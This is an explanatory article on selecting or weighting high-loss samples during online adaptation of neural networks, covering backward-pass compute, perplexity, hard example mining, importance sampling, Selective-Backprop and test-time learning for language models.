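# Training on high-loss samples during online adaptation: speed, bias and instability

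## Loss, perplexity and learning from a stream

Online adaptation means updating a machine-learning model on data as the data arrive, usually with one pass over the stream. What the model learns from one example can change its prediction on the next. *Online Learning for LLMs* (Derehag, 2026) describes an assistant that updates a small set of weights for one user whenever that user corrects an answer. The assistant is built on a large language model, a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. If the stream consists of the unlabelled inputs that the model has to handle in use, the practice is called test-time learning.

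Every update takes computation, and a stream may hold many samples that the model already predicts well. One proposal is to train on high-loss samples, meaning those the model predicts worst, and to skip the rest or give them less weight. A sample here is any unit that a program can select or weight, such as an image, a document, a prompt, a chunk of text or a single token.

### Loss, gradient and the update step

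A neural network turns an input into a prediction by way of a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, for which the usual symbol is θ. The prediction is typically a probability for each possible answer. For an image classifier the answers are classes. For a language model they are the tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, that could come next. The loss of a sample is a number for how badly the model predicted it, usually the negative log probability of the correct answer y for the input x:

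ℓ(θ) = −log p(y | x; θ)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 4.61 when it is 0.01. The loss has no upper limit. Since it depends on the model's current parameters, the same sample's loss can go from high to low within a day.

The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ(θ), holds one number per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Training moves all parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

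θ(new) = θ − η ∇ℓ(θ)

The factor η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. When the gradient comes from one sample or a small batch instead of the whole dataset, the procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

### Why the backward pass costs more

Computing the loss takes a forward pass, which runs the input through the network's layers to produce a prediction. A backward pass then computes the gradient, starting at the loss and working back through the same layers. Matrix multiplication makes up nearly all the computation in both passes.

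A layer that multiplies its input X by its weights W computes one matrix product, Y = XW, in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it receives G, the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, and computes two products. XᵀG is the gradient for the layer's weights, which the update needs, and GWᵀ is the gradient for its input, which the layer below needs to continue the backward pass. Each of these products takes as much computation as the forward one, as *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) sets out for the standard language-model architecture. *TESSERA v2* (2026) counts two arithmetic operations per parameter and token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

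The research organisation Epoch AI measured the ratio with a profiler and found it was between 1:1 and 3:1, with 2:1 typical for deep networks trained in large batches. The lowest layer has no layer beneath it, so it needs only one of the two products, which lowers the ratio in shallow networks. With very small batches, the computation for updating the weights becomes significant and raises the ratio.

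This is why skipping is appealing. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute, training on a sample takes 3. A program that runs the forward pass on every sample but the backward pass on only a quarter of them uses 1.5 units per sample on average, half as much. Skipping can never save more than two thirds of the compute, because the program has to run the forward pass to find out which samples to skip. If the model had to run that pass anyway to answer a user, getting the loss takes almost no extra compute, and the backward pass is the only substantial addition.

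The saving is smaller when most weights stay fixed, as they usually do in test-time learning for language models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique, freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter, a pair of thin matrices added to some of the layers. The backward pass still carries the gradient through frozen layers but doesn't compute gradients for their weights. Under the estimate in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), the backward pass then takes little more compute than the forward pass, so running it on a quarter of the samples saves less than 40 percent of the compute. Derehag timed both passes on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with about a million trainable parameters. Over six exchanges with 64-token responses, repeating the forward computation took 34 seconds, and the backward pass and weight update together took 48.

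The same experiment avoided the repeated forward pass by keeping the intermediate results computed while answering. That added only 2.2 seconds of work, but it raised peak memory on the server from 3 to 16 GiB. A server that selects samples by loss can benefit from this only if it holds those results until the score is available, even for samples it then skips.

### Perplexity

A text consists of many tokens, each with its own loss. Adding them up would make long texts look harder than short ones, so the usual measure takes the average and then its exponential. For a text of n tokens x₁ … xₙ, the perplexity is

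PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all positions t. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* defines it in an equivalent way, as the inverse of the probability of the whole text, normalised for length by taking the n-th root.

Suppose a language model processes two four-token sentences that differ only in their last word, and suppose that each word is one token.

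| Sentence | Probability of each token | Loss of each token | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient took aspirin | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.69, 1.39, 0.69, 1.39 | 1.04 | 2.83 |
| The patient took quinine | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.01 | 0.69, 1.39, 0.69, 4.61 | 1.84 | 6.32 |

A perplexity of 2.83 means the model predicted the first sentence as well, on average, as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely words at each position. The textbook gives the example of a language with three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue".

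In the table, "quinine" accounts for more than 60 percent of the second sentence's total loss. Selecting whole sentences by high perplexity would include all four tokens because of that one, whereas selecting individual tokens can include "quinine" and leave out "The patient took". A rule to train on what the model predicts worst therefore has to specify the unit of selection, such as a sentence or a token.

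Perplexity is the exponential of average loss, so ranking texts by either one gives the same order. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if both models use the same token vocabulary, and a model's perplexity is artificially low on text it has already trained on.

### The online loop

That last point dictates the order of operations in online adaptation, where the model has to predict each sample before it learns from it:

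1. A sample arrives from the stream.
2. The model predicts it with its current parameters.
3. A program computes the loss and, from the loss, a selection score.
4. If the score is high enough, the program runs the backward pass and updates the model. Otherwise the parameters stay as they are, and the next sample arrives.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *GradLev*, write the loop without the skipping step as θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, ∇ℓₜ(θₜ)), where U is whichever update rule is used. The goal is to keep the average of ℓₜ(θₜ) low. Each ℓₜ(θₜ) is the loss on a token before the parameters are updated on it, so the average measures performance on new data.

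Researchers have used this loop on language models for some time, under the name dynamic evaluation. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, credit the proposal to Mikolov and colleagues in 2010. Their version split a test text into five-word segments, then scored each segment and took one update step on it before moving to the next, without selecting which segments to train on. The method relies on patterns recurring within a text, since a word that has occurred once in a document is likely to occur again. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it lowered the perplexity of a strong recurrent network from 66.1 to 44.3.

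More recently, *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) ran the loop on open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters. The model scores a chunk of 128 tokens with the preceding 2,048 tokens as context, takes one SGD step on a subset of the weights in the last quarter of its layers, and returns to its original weights at the start of the next document. This took 1.34 to 1.49 times as long as running the frozen model. The slowdown was modest because the backward pass had to go through only a quarter of the layers. The loop lowered loss over a document by 5 to 8 percent in models with standard attention, but by less than 1 percent in models that replace most of their attention layers with a linear variant. Saka attributes the difference to the linear layers' internal state, which already adapts to the text as the model reads it.

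In ordinary training, the developer shuffles a fixed dataset and goes through it several times, so a sample skipped on one pass appears again on the next. In a stream, a skipped sample normally does not return. The developer also does not control the order of the samples, and neighbouring ones tend to resemble each other, as consecutive paragraphs of a book do.

Offline test-time learning is easily mistaken for online adaptation. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents TLM, a method that updates a model on high-perplexity prompts, and distinguishes an offline setting from an online one. In the offline setting, the model updates on all the test inputs before it answers any of them, so the last question can help with the first. In the online setting, it answers the inputs in sequence and updates along the way, once every 100 inputs in the paper's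 experiments. An assistant with users waiting for replies can only update online, and a gain measured offline is weak evidence of how fast a model improves over a stream.

### Where the targets come from

A loss compares a prediction with a target, and the target can come from three places.

The target can be a true label from someone outside the model, such as a person who has marked the cars in a photograph or a user who corrects an answer. Such labels are scarce in deployment and can arrive late. Derehag notes that if the user's feedback comes after the server has discarded its intermediate results, training may need a complete new forward pass.

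The target can be the next token observed in a text. The model predicts each token before seeing it, and the actual token is then the correct answer, so any text can serve as training data without labelling. Dynamic evaluation and test-time learning on a user's prompt both work this way.

The model can also produce the target itself, as a predicted class or as generated text. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study language-model agents, which act in an environment over many turns, and update them in the middle of a task. They compare training on the agent's own reasoning and actions, on the observations that the environment returns, and on a summary of progress from a separate model call. Training on the agent's own text creates a feedback loop, because each update changes the model that writes the next piece of training text. The loop is looser with observations,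 though the agent's actions still influence what it observes.

High loss means something different in each case. Suppose a classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99. Its loss against the true label is at least 4.61, since the right class has a probability of at most 0.01, but its loss against its own top answer is 0.01. The second loss measures how unsure the model is, so a confident mistake looks like an easy sample. When the model predicts the next token of a text, a high loss means it gave the actual continuation a low probability. This can happen because the model lacks some knowledge or because nobody could have predicted that word.

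### Selection and weighting

Once each sample has a score, the score can act on the update in two ways, and one formula covers both:

θ(new) = θ − η · w · ∇ℓ(θ)

Selection sets w to either 1 or 0, so the program uses the sample or skips it. Weighting allows w to be any number from 0 upwards, which amounts to giving each sample its own learning rate. Only selection saves backward passes, because a sample with a weight of 0.1 takes as much compute to train on as one with a weight of 1. TLM combines the two by skipping prompts below a perplexity threshold and weighting those above it.

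Weighting can, however, be applied to individual tokens rather than whole updates, and Wang and colleagues compared this with skipping updates. They measure repetition rather than loss, scoring how much the new training text repeats what the agent has already trained on in the same episode. One variant skips the entire update when the overlap is too large. The other lowers the weight of only the repeated tokens, so a new object name in the middle of a familiar sentence still has its full effect. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on its own text solved 53.1 percent of tasks with no filter, 53.8 percent with skipping and 55.7 percent with weighting. The standard errors are between 1.4 and 1.9 points, so this is weak evidence at best for the ordering, and skipping did better than weighting for a smaller model trained on observations.

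### Hard example mining in object detection

The idea of concentrating on badly predicted samples is older than deep learning. It developed in object detection, where a program has to find and name the objects in an image. Older sliding-window detectors examine a huge number of image regions, nearly all of them background. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, put the imbalance at up to 100,000 background regions for every object, and at around 70 to 1 for later detectors that first propose promising regions. Most of the background regions are sky, grass or wall, and a detector soon learns to dismiss them.

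The standard remedy, called bootstrapping or hard negative mining, goes back at least to Sung and Poggio's work on face detection in the mid-1990s. They trained a detector on all the faces and a small random set of backgrounds, ran it on more images, added the regions it mistook for faces to the training set and trained again. This method requires freezing the model during each search, which was acceptable for the small models of the time. Deep networks need hundreds of thousands of SGD steps, and long pauses between them would slow training badly.

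Online hard example mining moved the search for hard examples into each SGD step. Each step takes two images, which together contain about 4,000 candidate regions. The network runs all the regions forward and sorts them by loss. Among regions that overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest loss, so that the same patch of image does not count several times. The 128 remaining regions with the highest loss then go through the backward pass. The forward pass takes little compute here because the regions of an image share most of their computation.

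Earlier methods drew regions at random, with a fixed ratio of one object to three backgrounds. The new method needed no such ratio, because the loss of a neglected class rises until the method selects its regions again. It raised one detector's mean average precision by 2.4 points on a standard benchmark. Setting the loss of the unselected regions to zero gave the correct update, but the software of the time still ran the backward pass on all 4,000 regions. An implementation that skipped the unselected regions was more than twice as fast.

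A related technique, focal loss, keeps every region but gives the easy ones less weight. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued in *Loss Rank Mining* that focal loss depends on the exact form of the loss function and so does not suit every detector. They returned to selection, using it in a fast detector that proposes no regions, and reported gains of over 5 points on one dataset and over 2 on another.

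"Online" in the name of the 2016 method refers to selection during SGD. The detector made many passes over a fixed, human-labelled dataset, not a stream. Detection also suits the method because most candidates are known in advance to be easy background, from which the detector has little left to learn. Selective-Backprop (2019) applied loss-based skipping to image classification, where the case for it has to rest on more general grounds.

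## The case for training on the examples a model predicts worst

A sample that the model already predicts well barely changes it, because the gradient is close to zero, yet the backward pass takes as much compute as for any other sample. As the model improves, it predicts more of its data well, so a growing share of the compute goes into updates that do almost nothing. The forward pass takes less compute than the backward pass and already yields the loss that identifies these samples. A program can skip their backward passes and train on samples that do change the model, so the model should improve faster for the same compute.

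Online adaptation looks like a good setting for training on high-loss examples. The model has usually been trained already, so it predicts much of the stream well from the start, and it often has to run the forward pass anyway.

### Why a low loss means a small gradient

A classifier or language model ends in one number per possible answer, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ … z_K into probabilities:

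p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If y is the correct answer, the loss is

ℓ = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

To get the gradient, differentiate this with respect to one logit z_k. The second term gives exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is p_k again. The first term gives −1 if k is the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The gradient with respect to all the logits is therefore p − e_y, where e_y is the one-hot label, a vector with 1 at the correct answer and 0 everywhere else. Its squared length is

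‖p − e_y‖² = (1 − p_y)² + Σ p_k², summed over the wrong answers k

The probabilities of the wrong answers add up to 1 − p_y, so the sum of their squares lies between 0 and (1 − p_y)². It follows that

(1 − p_y) ≤ ‖p − e_y‖ ≤ √2 · (1 − p_y)

The length is near the lower end of its range when the model spreads the remaining probability over many wrong answers, and at the upper end when the model puts all of it on one wrong answer.

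| Probability of the correct answer | Loss | Length of the logit gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 to 1.27 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1.00 to 1.41 |

The argument is solid where loss and gradient shrink together, as they do in the upper rows. When the correct answer has a probability of 0.99, the gradient on the logits is about a fiftieth as large as when the probability is 0.5.

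In the lower rows, loss is a poorer guide to gradient length, because the loss can grow without bound while the gradient length never exceeds √2. As the probability falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, the loss quadruples but the gradient grows by only about 11 percent. A program that weights samples in proportion to their loss would give the second sample four times the weight of the first, although their gradients are almost the same length. Ranking samples by loss avoids most of this exaggeration, because a rank doesn't depend on how far apart two losses are.

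Training changes the parameters, however, and two samples with the same loss can have parameter gradients of different lengths. For the last layer's weights, the gradient's length is the length of the logit gradient, ‖p − e_y‖, times the length of the layer's input, which differs between samples. For lower layers, the backward pass multiplies the logit gradient by further matrices that also depend on the sample.

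Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018) argued in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* that the normalisation steps in modern networks even out most of these other factors, so the logit gradient alone should be a good guide to the length of the full gradient. To test this, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and computed the true gradient length for individual images. The score from the logit gradient tracked it almost perfectly, but the loss tracked it only where gradients were very small, as the table suggests.

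### Importance sampling

Favouring some samples normally changes what the model learns on average. Importance sampling is a way to favour them without this side effect. Suppose a dataset has N samples, and sample i has the gradient gᵢ. The update that training aims for uses their average, ḡ = (1/N) Σ gᵢ. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Draw one sample, with probability qᵢ for sample i.
2. Compute its gradient gᵢ.
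3. Multiply the gradient by 1/(N·qᵢ) and update the model with the result.

If sample i is drawn with probability qᵢ and its gradient gᵢ is divided by N·qᵢ, it contributes qᵢ · gᵢ/(N·qᵢ) = gᵢ/N per draw on average. The average update is therefore the mean gradient ḡ for any choice of probabilities, as long as every sample with a nonzero gradient can be drawn.

What the probabilities do change is the variance, meaning how far single updates scatter around the average:

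V = (1/N²) · Σ ‖gᵢ‖²/qᵢ − ‖ḡ‖²

Katharopoulos and Fleuret show why training is faster when gradient estimates vary less. On average, a step with learning rate η reduces the squared distance between the parameters and their optimum by η²V less than a step with the exact gradient ḡ would, where V is the variance of the gradient estimate.

Only the sum in V depends on the probabilities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

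(Σ ‖gᵢ‖)² ≤ (Σ ‖gᵢ‖²/qᵢ) · (Σ qᵢ) = Σ ‖gᵢ‖²/qᵢ

since the probabilities add up to 1. The left side is fixed, so it is the lowest value the sum can take. The two sides are equal exactly when each qᵢ is proportional to ‖gᵢ‖. Drawing samples in proportion to gradient length therefore gives the smallest variance possible.

Take a model with one parameter and a dataset of four samples:

| Sample | Gradient | Draw probability | Correction 1/(N·qᵢ) | Corrected gradient |
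|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B | −1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| D | 6 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 2.5 |

The true average gradient is 2. If the program draws all four samples equally often, the average update is correct, but the variance is 6.5. With the probabilities in the table, the average update is still 0.1 · 2.5 − 0.1 · 2.5 + 0.2 · 2.5 + 0.6 · 2.5 = 2, and the variance falls to 2.25. The program draws sample D more often but takes a smaller step each time. If it used these probabilities without the correction, the average update would be 4, twice the true value.

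The benefit depends on getting the probabilities roughly right. Suppose a score exaggerates the importance of sample D, and the program draws it with a probability of 0.91 and each of the others with 0.03. The corrected average is still 2, but the variance is about 11, higher than with equal draws. Loss can exaggerate a sample's importance in this way, and Katharopoulos and Fleuret found that drawing samples in proportion to loss increased the variance, especially early in training.

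Their own method chooses samples by their logit gradients. The program scores a large batch of B samples with a forward pass, then trains on a smaller batch of b drawn from it, with the correction. If a forward pass on one sample takes one unit of compute and a backward pass takes two, each step takes B + 3b units. Drawing 16 samples from 48 then takes 96 units, as much as training on 32 random samples. The method is worthwhile only if it reduces the variance at least as much as doubling the batch would, so the program estimates the reduction during training and uses ordinary sampling until the estimate is high enough.

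Katharopoulos and Fleuret compared methods at equal running time. They fine-tuned a pretrained network to recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene, and after half an hour the test error was 28.1 percent with their method and 33.7 percent with ordinary sampling. When they trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10, their method reduced the final test error from 8.7 to 7.9 percent. Sampling examples in proportion to their loss also gave some speedup on CIFAR-10, but it gave none on the harder CIFAR-100 and slowed the training of a recurrent network that read images of digits pixel by pixel.

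Most work on high-loss samples leaves the correction out. In *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2015) ranked all training samples by their most recent loss, highest first, and made the probability of drawing a sample fall exponentially with its rank. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning language models, traces online batch selection to this work. In Loshchilov and Hutter's experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the model reached a given error about five times sooner than with ordinary training, or about three times sooner after they tuned the settings of both methods. Preliminary experiments on CIFAR-10 showed no gain over the usual shuffling of the data.

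In the paper's experiments, adding the correction lowered validation accuracy. The paper also cites a 2007 warning by Geoffrey Hinton that a single update on a rarely drawn sample can change the network abruptly, because the sample carries a large correction factor and its gradient may have grown since it was last drawn.

### Selective-Backprop

The best-known method for skipping backward passes by loss is Selective-Backprop, which Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*. It needs no stored score for each sample in the dataset, only a list of the last R losses:

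1. The program runs the forward pass on a sample and adds its loss to the list.
2. It computes what fraction of the losses in the list are no higher than this one. This fraction is the cumulative distribution function of recent losses, CDF(loss).
3. It selects the sample with probability CDF(loss)^β, where β is a positive constant.
4. Once the selected samples fill a batch, it runs the backward pass on them and updates the model.

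With β = 2, a sample at the median of recent losses has a 25 percent chance of selection. One at the 90th percentile has an 81 percent chance, and one at the 10th percentile has a 1 percent chance. Since a new sample is equally likely to fall at any percentile u between 0 and 1, the average share selected is

∫₀¹ u^β du = 1/(β + 1)

A program trains on half of the samples for β = 1, a third for β = 2 and a quarter for β = 3. The share does not depend on how high the losses are, so a program with β = 2 trains on a third of a stream even when the model predicts all of it well.

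As evidence that the skipped samples contribute little, Jiang and colleagues computed the gradient from only the tenth of images with the highest losses. More than 80 percent of its components had the same sign as in the gradient from all the images. They then measured the time that an image classifier needed to come within a certain distance of the final error of ordinary training:

| Dataset | Share selected | Final error of ordinary training | Speedup to 1.2 times that error | Speedup to 1.4 times that error |
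|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25% | 1.72% | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 2.96% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 18.21% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The speedup is by far the largest on SVHN, which has about 600,000 training images of digits, many of them nearly redundant. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. Selecting a smaller share of samples made learning faster at first but left a higher final error, and ordinary training ended up ahead when the time budget was very large. A variant that reused each sample's loss for up to three epochs (passes through the dataset) reached the target errors another 26 percent faster on average, but it doesn't help when training makes only a single pass over a stream.

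### What skipping actually saves

A program that trains on a third of its samples runs a third as many backward passes, but the speedup is less than threefold because it still runs every sample forward to score it. If a forward pass takes 1 unit and a backward pass takes 2, training on every sample takes 3 units per sample. Training on a selected share r takes 1 + 2r units if the program keeps the intermediate results of the scoring pass, or 1 + 3r if it discards them and runs the selected samples forward again, as the implementation by Jiang and colleagues did.

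| Share selected | Speedup if the program reuses the scoring pass | Speedup with a second forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1/3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1/4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 1/10 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

With a second forward pass, selection takes more compute than training on every sample if the program keeps more than two thirds of them. *LACS* (2026), which selects samples by the model's confidence, reports that scoring and training together took about 4.5 percent more arithmetic than training on everything. Under this formula, that corresponds to keeping about 71 percent of the samples.

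Training only a small adapter for a language model makes the backward pass take less compute, so selecting a third of the samples speeds up training by a factor of at most 1.5, or 1.2 with a second forward pass.

These figures cast some doubt on the speedup of 3.4 on SVHN. Selecting a quarter of the images with a second forward pass can make each epoch only about 1.7 times as fast. The rest of the speedup would have to come from needing fewer epochs, and measuring the time to reach a target error can exaggerate that saving. The learning rate dropped tenfold after epoch 60 and again after epoch 120, and error usually falls sharply at such drops. If one run barely reaches the target after the first drop and the other narrowly misses it and has to wait for the second, a small difference in error doubles the time to reach the target.

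Selecting samples from a stream doesn't make them arrive any sooner. If the hardware can keep up with the stream, a model that skips two thirds of the samples uses less compute than one that trains on all of them. It can adapt faster only if the program uses the saved compute for something useful, such as extra steps on the hard samples, or if training on the easy ones would have done harm.

### Comparisons at equal time

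Counting epochs or updates instead of time can make a slow method look fast. Sahayam, Zakkam and Jayaraman (2023), in *Can we learn better with hard samples?*, repeatedly trained on the 20 percent of mini-batches with the highest loss. One network converged on CIFAR-10 in the equivalent of 74 epochs instead of 80, an 8 percent gain for the same number of backward passes. But each step took 0.0996 seconds instead of 0.0310, so the method took about three times as long.

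Even comparing methods by hours of training can mislead, because of the learning rate. Developers usually lower it gradually to near zero, and a model performs best at the end of this schedule. Suppose two methods run for the same number of updates, and one finishes in half the time. At that point the slower run still has a high learning rate, so it looks worse than it would if its schedule had also ended there. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key et al., 2023) found this problem in several papers on efficient training, including the one on Selective-Backprop.

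One study gave every method the same time budget and set every learning-rate schedule to end when that time ran out. It trained a 120-million-parameter version of BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words, from scratch on web text for 6, 12 or 24 hours, then fine-tuned it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. After 6 hours, Selective-Backprop scored 75.3 on GLUE and ordinary training scored 77.1. After 24 hours, the scores were 77.9 and 78.3, a difference within the spread between runs. Selective-Backprop also had a higher loss on held-out text, at 2.18 against 2.10.

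They then let Selective-Backprop run for as many updates as ordinary training, ignoring the extra time that selection takes. With β = 1 this took about 1.7 times as long, as the accounting above predicts, because filling a batch means scoring twice as many samples, so an update takes 2 + 3 units per selected sample instead of 3. Held-out loss was still 2.23, against 2.21 for ordinary training, and the GLUE scores were practically equal, so selecting by loss had not produced better updates. This result is relevant to online adaptation because the model saw most of its text only once. But it started from random weights, when there are few well-predicted samples to skip.

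More recent experiments include already trained models. Choi (2026), in *CAPSkip*, argues that scoring samples one at a time misses how their gradients combine. Many small gradients can add up to a large one if they point the same way, and two sizeable gradients can cancel if they point in opposite directions. CAPSkip runs a batch of 128 images forward and considers skipping only those the model classifies correctly. It sorts these by the length of their last-layer gradient and skips as many as it can, starting with the shortest, while keeping the length of the skipped images' summed gradient below 9 percent of the whole batch's. This limits the distortion of the last layer's gradient, but not that of the layers below.

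Choi fine-tuned a pretrained image transformer on CIFAR-100 for 103 epochs. CAPSkip ran the backward pass on about 35 percent of the images and, by reusing the scoring pass, took 0.576 times as long as ordinary training, close to the 0.57 that the formula 1 + 2r predicts. Choi then gave ordinary training the same time, enough for 59 epochs, and shortened its learning-rate schedule to match. Over three runs each, CAPSkip reached 87.25 percent accuracy and ordinary training reached 87.00 percent, a difference of 0.25 points with a 95 percent interval from 0.08 to 0.42.

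That is a real but small gain, and it may have little to do with which images were chosen. A control that skipped images at random, and gave some of the others more weight to compensate, did as well as ordinary training in the same time. The difference between this control and CAPSkip was small enough that, with only three runs, it could be due to chance. Selective-Backprop did 0.39 points worse than ordinary training at equal running time, although it used the same fast implementation and a similar share of images.

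When a model was trained from scratch over 200 epochs, CAPSkip kept about 74 percent of the images and saved 8 percent of the time, but showed no clear advantage in time to a target accuracy. In another test, Choi raised the limit on the skipped gradient from 9 to 100 percent and accuracy fell by 3.75 points, so the images that the model already classified correctly were still useful for training.

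*Predictive Batch Scheduling* (Rasal, 2026) removes the scoring pass for language models. A linear formula predicts each text's loss from its length and simple statistics on how common and how varied its tokens are. The program sorts a buffer of 1,000 texts into thirds by predicted loss and draws from the high, middle and low thirds with probabilities of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. This adds less than 1 percent to the training time, so a comparison at equal steps is nearly the same as a comparison at equal training time.

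A 130-million-parameter model trained from scratch had an evaluation loss 5 percent higher than the baseline's after 2,000 steps, but 6 to 13 percent lower at the four later checkpoints. This is weak evidence because each method was run only once and the evaluation losses were very low, between 0.005 and 0.0144. Even a loss of 0.0144 means a perplexity of about 1.015, far lower than ordinary text allows, which suggests that the test was unusually easy or that something in the setup exposed the answers to the model. At 6,000 steps, the loss was 11 percent lower than the baseline's even though predicted losses had almost no correlation with actual ones, so it is hard to attribute the gain to selecting examples by loss.

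The simplest rule is to update only on examples that the model misclassifies. Pache and van Rossum (2026), in *Mistake gating leads to energy and memory efficient continual learning*, tested it on networks that process one image at a time, much as in a stream. Under this rule, learning stops as soon as the training images are on the right side of the boundary between classes, however narrowly, and with a small learning rate the network never reached the highest test accuracies. Their main version also updates on any image that the network has ever misclassified.

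This rule cut the number of updates by 50 to 80 percent at equal test accuracy, a reduction similar to Selective-Backprop's. It usually took more forward passes, but a small network on MNIST still needed only half the processor time. On CIFAR-10 from scratch, the rule saved nothing because the network got almost every image wrong at first. When a network trained on seven of the ten classes then learned the other three with its earlier layers frozen, the rule roughly halved the updates and barely changed the learning curves.

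The rule has two problems in online adaptation. The model sees each image only once, so remembering past mistakes has no effect and only the weaker, pure form of the rule remains. The rule also doesn't suit batches. If a model is right on 95 percent of samples, only about one in 700 batches of 128 contains no mistakes, so a program that skips whole batches would almost never skip one.

Across these tests, skipping low-loss samples helps most when the model already predicts most samples well, as in fine-tuning, adding classes to a trained network or training on a redundant dataset like SVHN. The gains mostly shrink or disappear when a model is trained from scratch. An adapting model usually does predict most samples well, but the best evidence that skipping helps in that case comes from image classifiers that went through a labelled dataset many times. None of these experiments updated a large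 language model on a stream.

### What the argument still assumes

The derivation establishes that samples with a low loss have small logit gradients. The case for training on high-loss samples needs several further premises:

1. **A high loss marks a useful update.** A long gradient moves the model a long way, but the move may not improve its predictions on other samples.
2. **The loss is reducible.** Some samples have a high loss because the label is wrong or the outcome is unpredictable. Selective-Backprop, for example, ended with a higher error than ordinary training when a fifth of the labels were wrong.
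3. **The changed objective is acceptable.** Without the correction 1/(N·qᵢ), the model no longer minimises its average loss over the data.
4. **The loop stays stable.** Each update changes the losses that decide the next selection. When Loshchilov and Hutter favoured high-loss samples very strongly, training sped up for about ten epochs, then stalled and sometimes diverged.
5. **Learning the selected samples does not damage the rest.** The loss on a skipped sample can rise while the model trains on others, and in a stream that sample may never come back to reveal it.

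## Perplexity as the selection score for language models

TLM applies the rule to large language models in use, which receive questions but no correct answers. It selects or skips each prompt as a whole. Hu and colleagues tested it on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using AdaptEval, a benchmark they built from 5,000 examples from each of ten public datasets. Four of the datasets cover specialist domains (geography, agriculture, medicine and finance), three contain general instructions, and three test reasoning.

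### Learning from a prompt without its answer

TLM lowers the loss on the prompt x, using the prompt's own tokens as targets. Ideally, an update would lower the loss on the correct answer y, −log P(y | x; θ), but y is unavailable during adaptation.

Learning to predict questions helps with answers only under a certain condition. Write g_x for the gradient of log P(x; θ) and g_y for the gradient of log P(y | x; θ). One update step on the prompt changes the parameters by η·g_x, and for a small step the effect on the answer is

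log P(y | x; θ(new)) ≈ log P(y | x; θ) + η · (g_x · g_y)

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product g_x · g_y is positive and the answer becomes more probable. Hu and colleagues assume this holds when a question and its answer are closely related in meaning.

They checked the assumption on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with 400 batches of 50 question–answer pairs from the specialist domains. The product was zero or positive in 98.75 percent of the batches and averaged +5.60. This is good evidence about the average over many prompts but weaker evidence about single prompts, and TLM updates on one prompt at a time. If each batch's figure is the mean of 50 independent, normally distributed products, 98.75 percent of batches would be positive even if only about 62 percent of the individual products were. The check also doesn't separate prompts by perplexity,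 so it supports training on prompts in general but not preferring high-perplexity ones.

Xu, Chen and Yin (2026), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, explain how the assumption can fail. The answer's log probability is a difference:

log P(y | x) = log P(x, y) − log P(x)

Training on the prompt raises log P(x), which by itself lowers the answer's probability given the prompt. That probability rises only if the update raises the joint log-probability of prompt and answer by more than it raises log P(x).

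In these experiments the model takes a few gradient steps on every prompt, without selection, and answers it before returning to its original weights for the next. On AdaptEval, one step at a fixed learning rate cut the loss per answer token of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model from 2.21 to 2.19. A second step raised it to 5.85, so the typical probability of a correct token fell from 11 percent to 0.3 percent. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model barely changed over five steps. The approximation above holds only for small steps, and a step that is harmless for one model can evidently severely degrade another. The learning rate of 0.05 was far above normal fine-tuning rates, so the collapse is not evidence against TLM's gentler settings.

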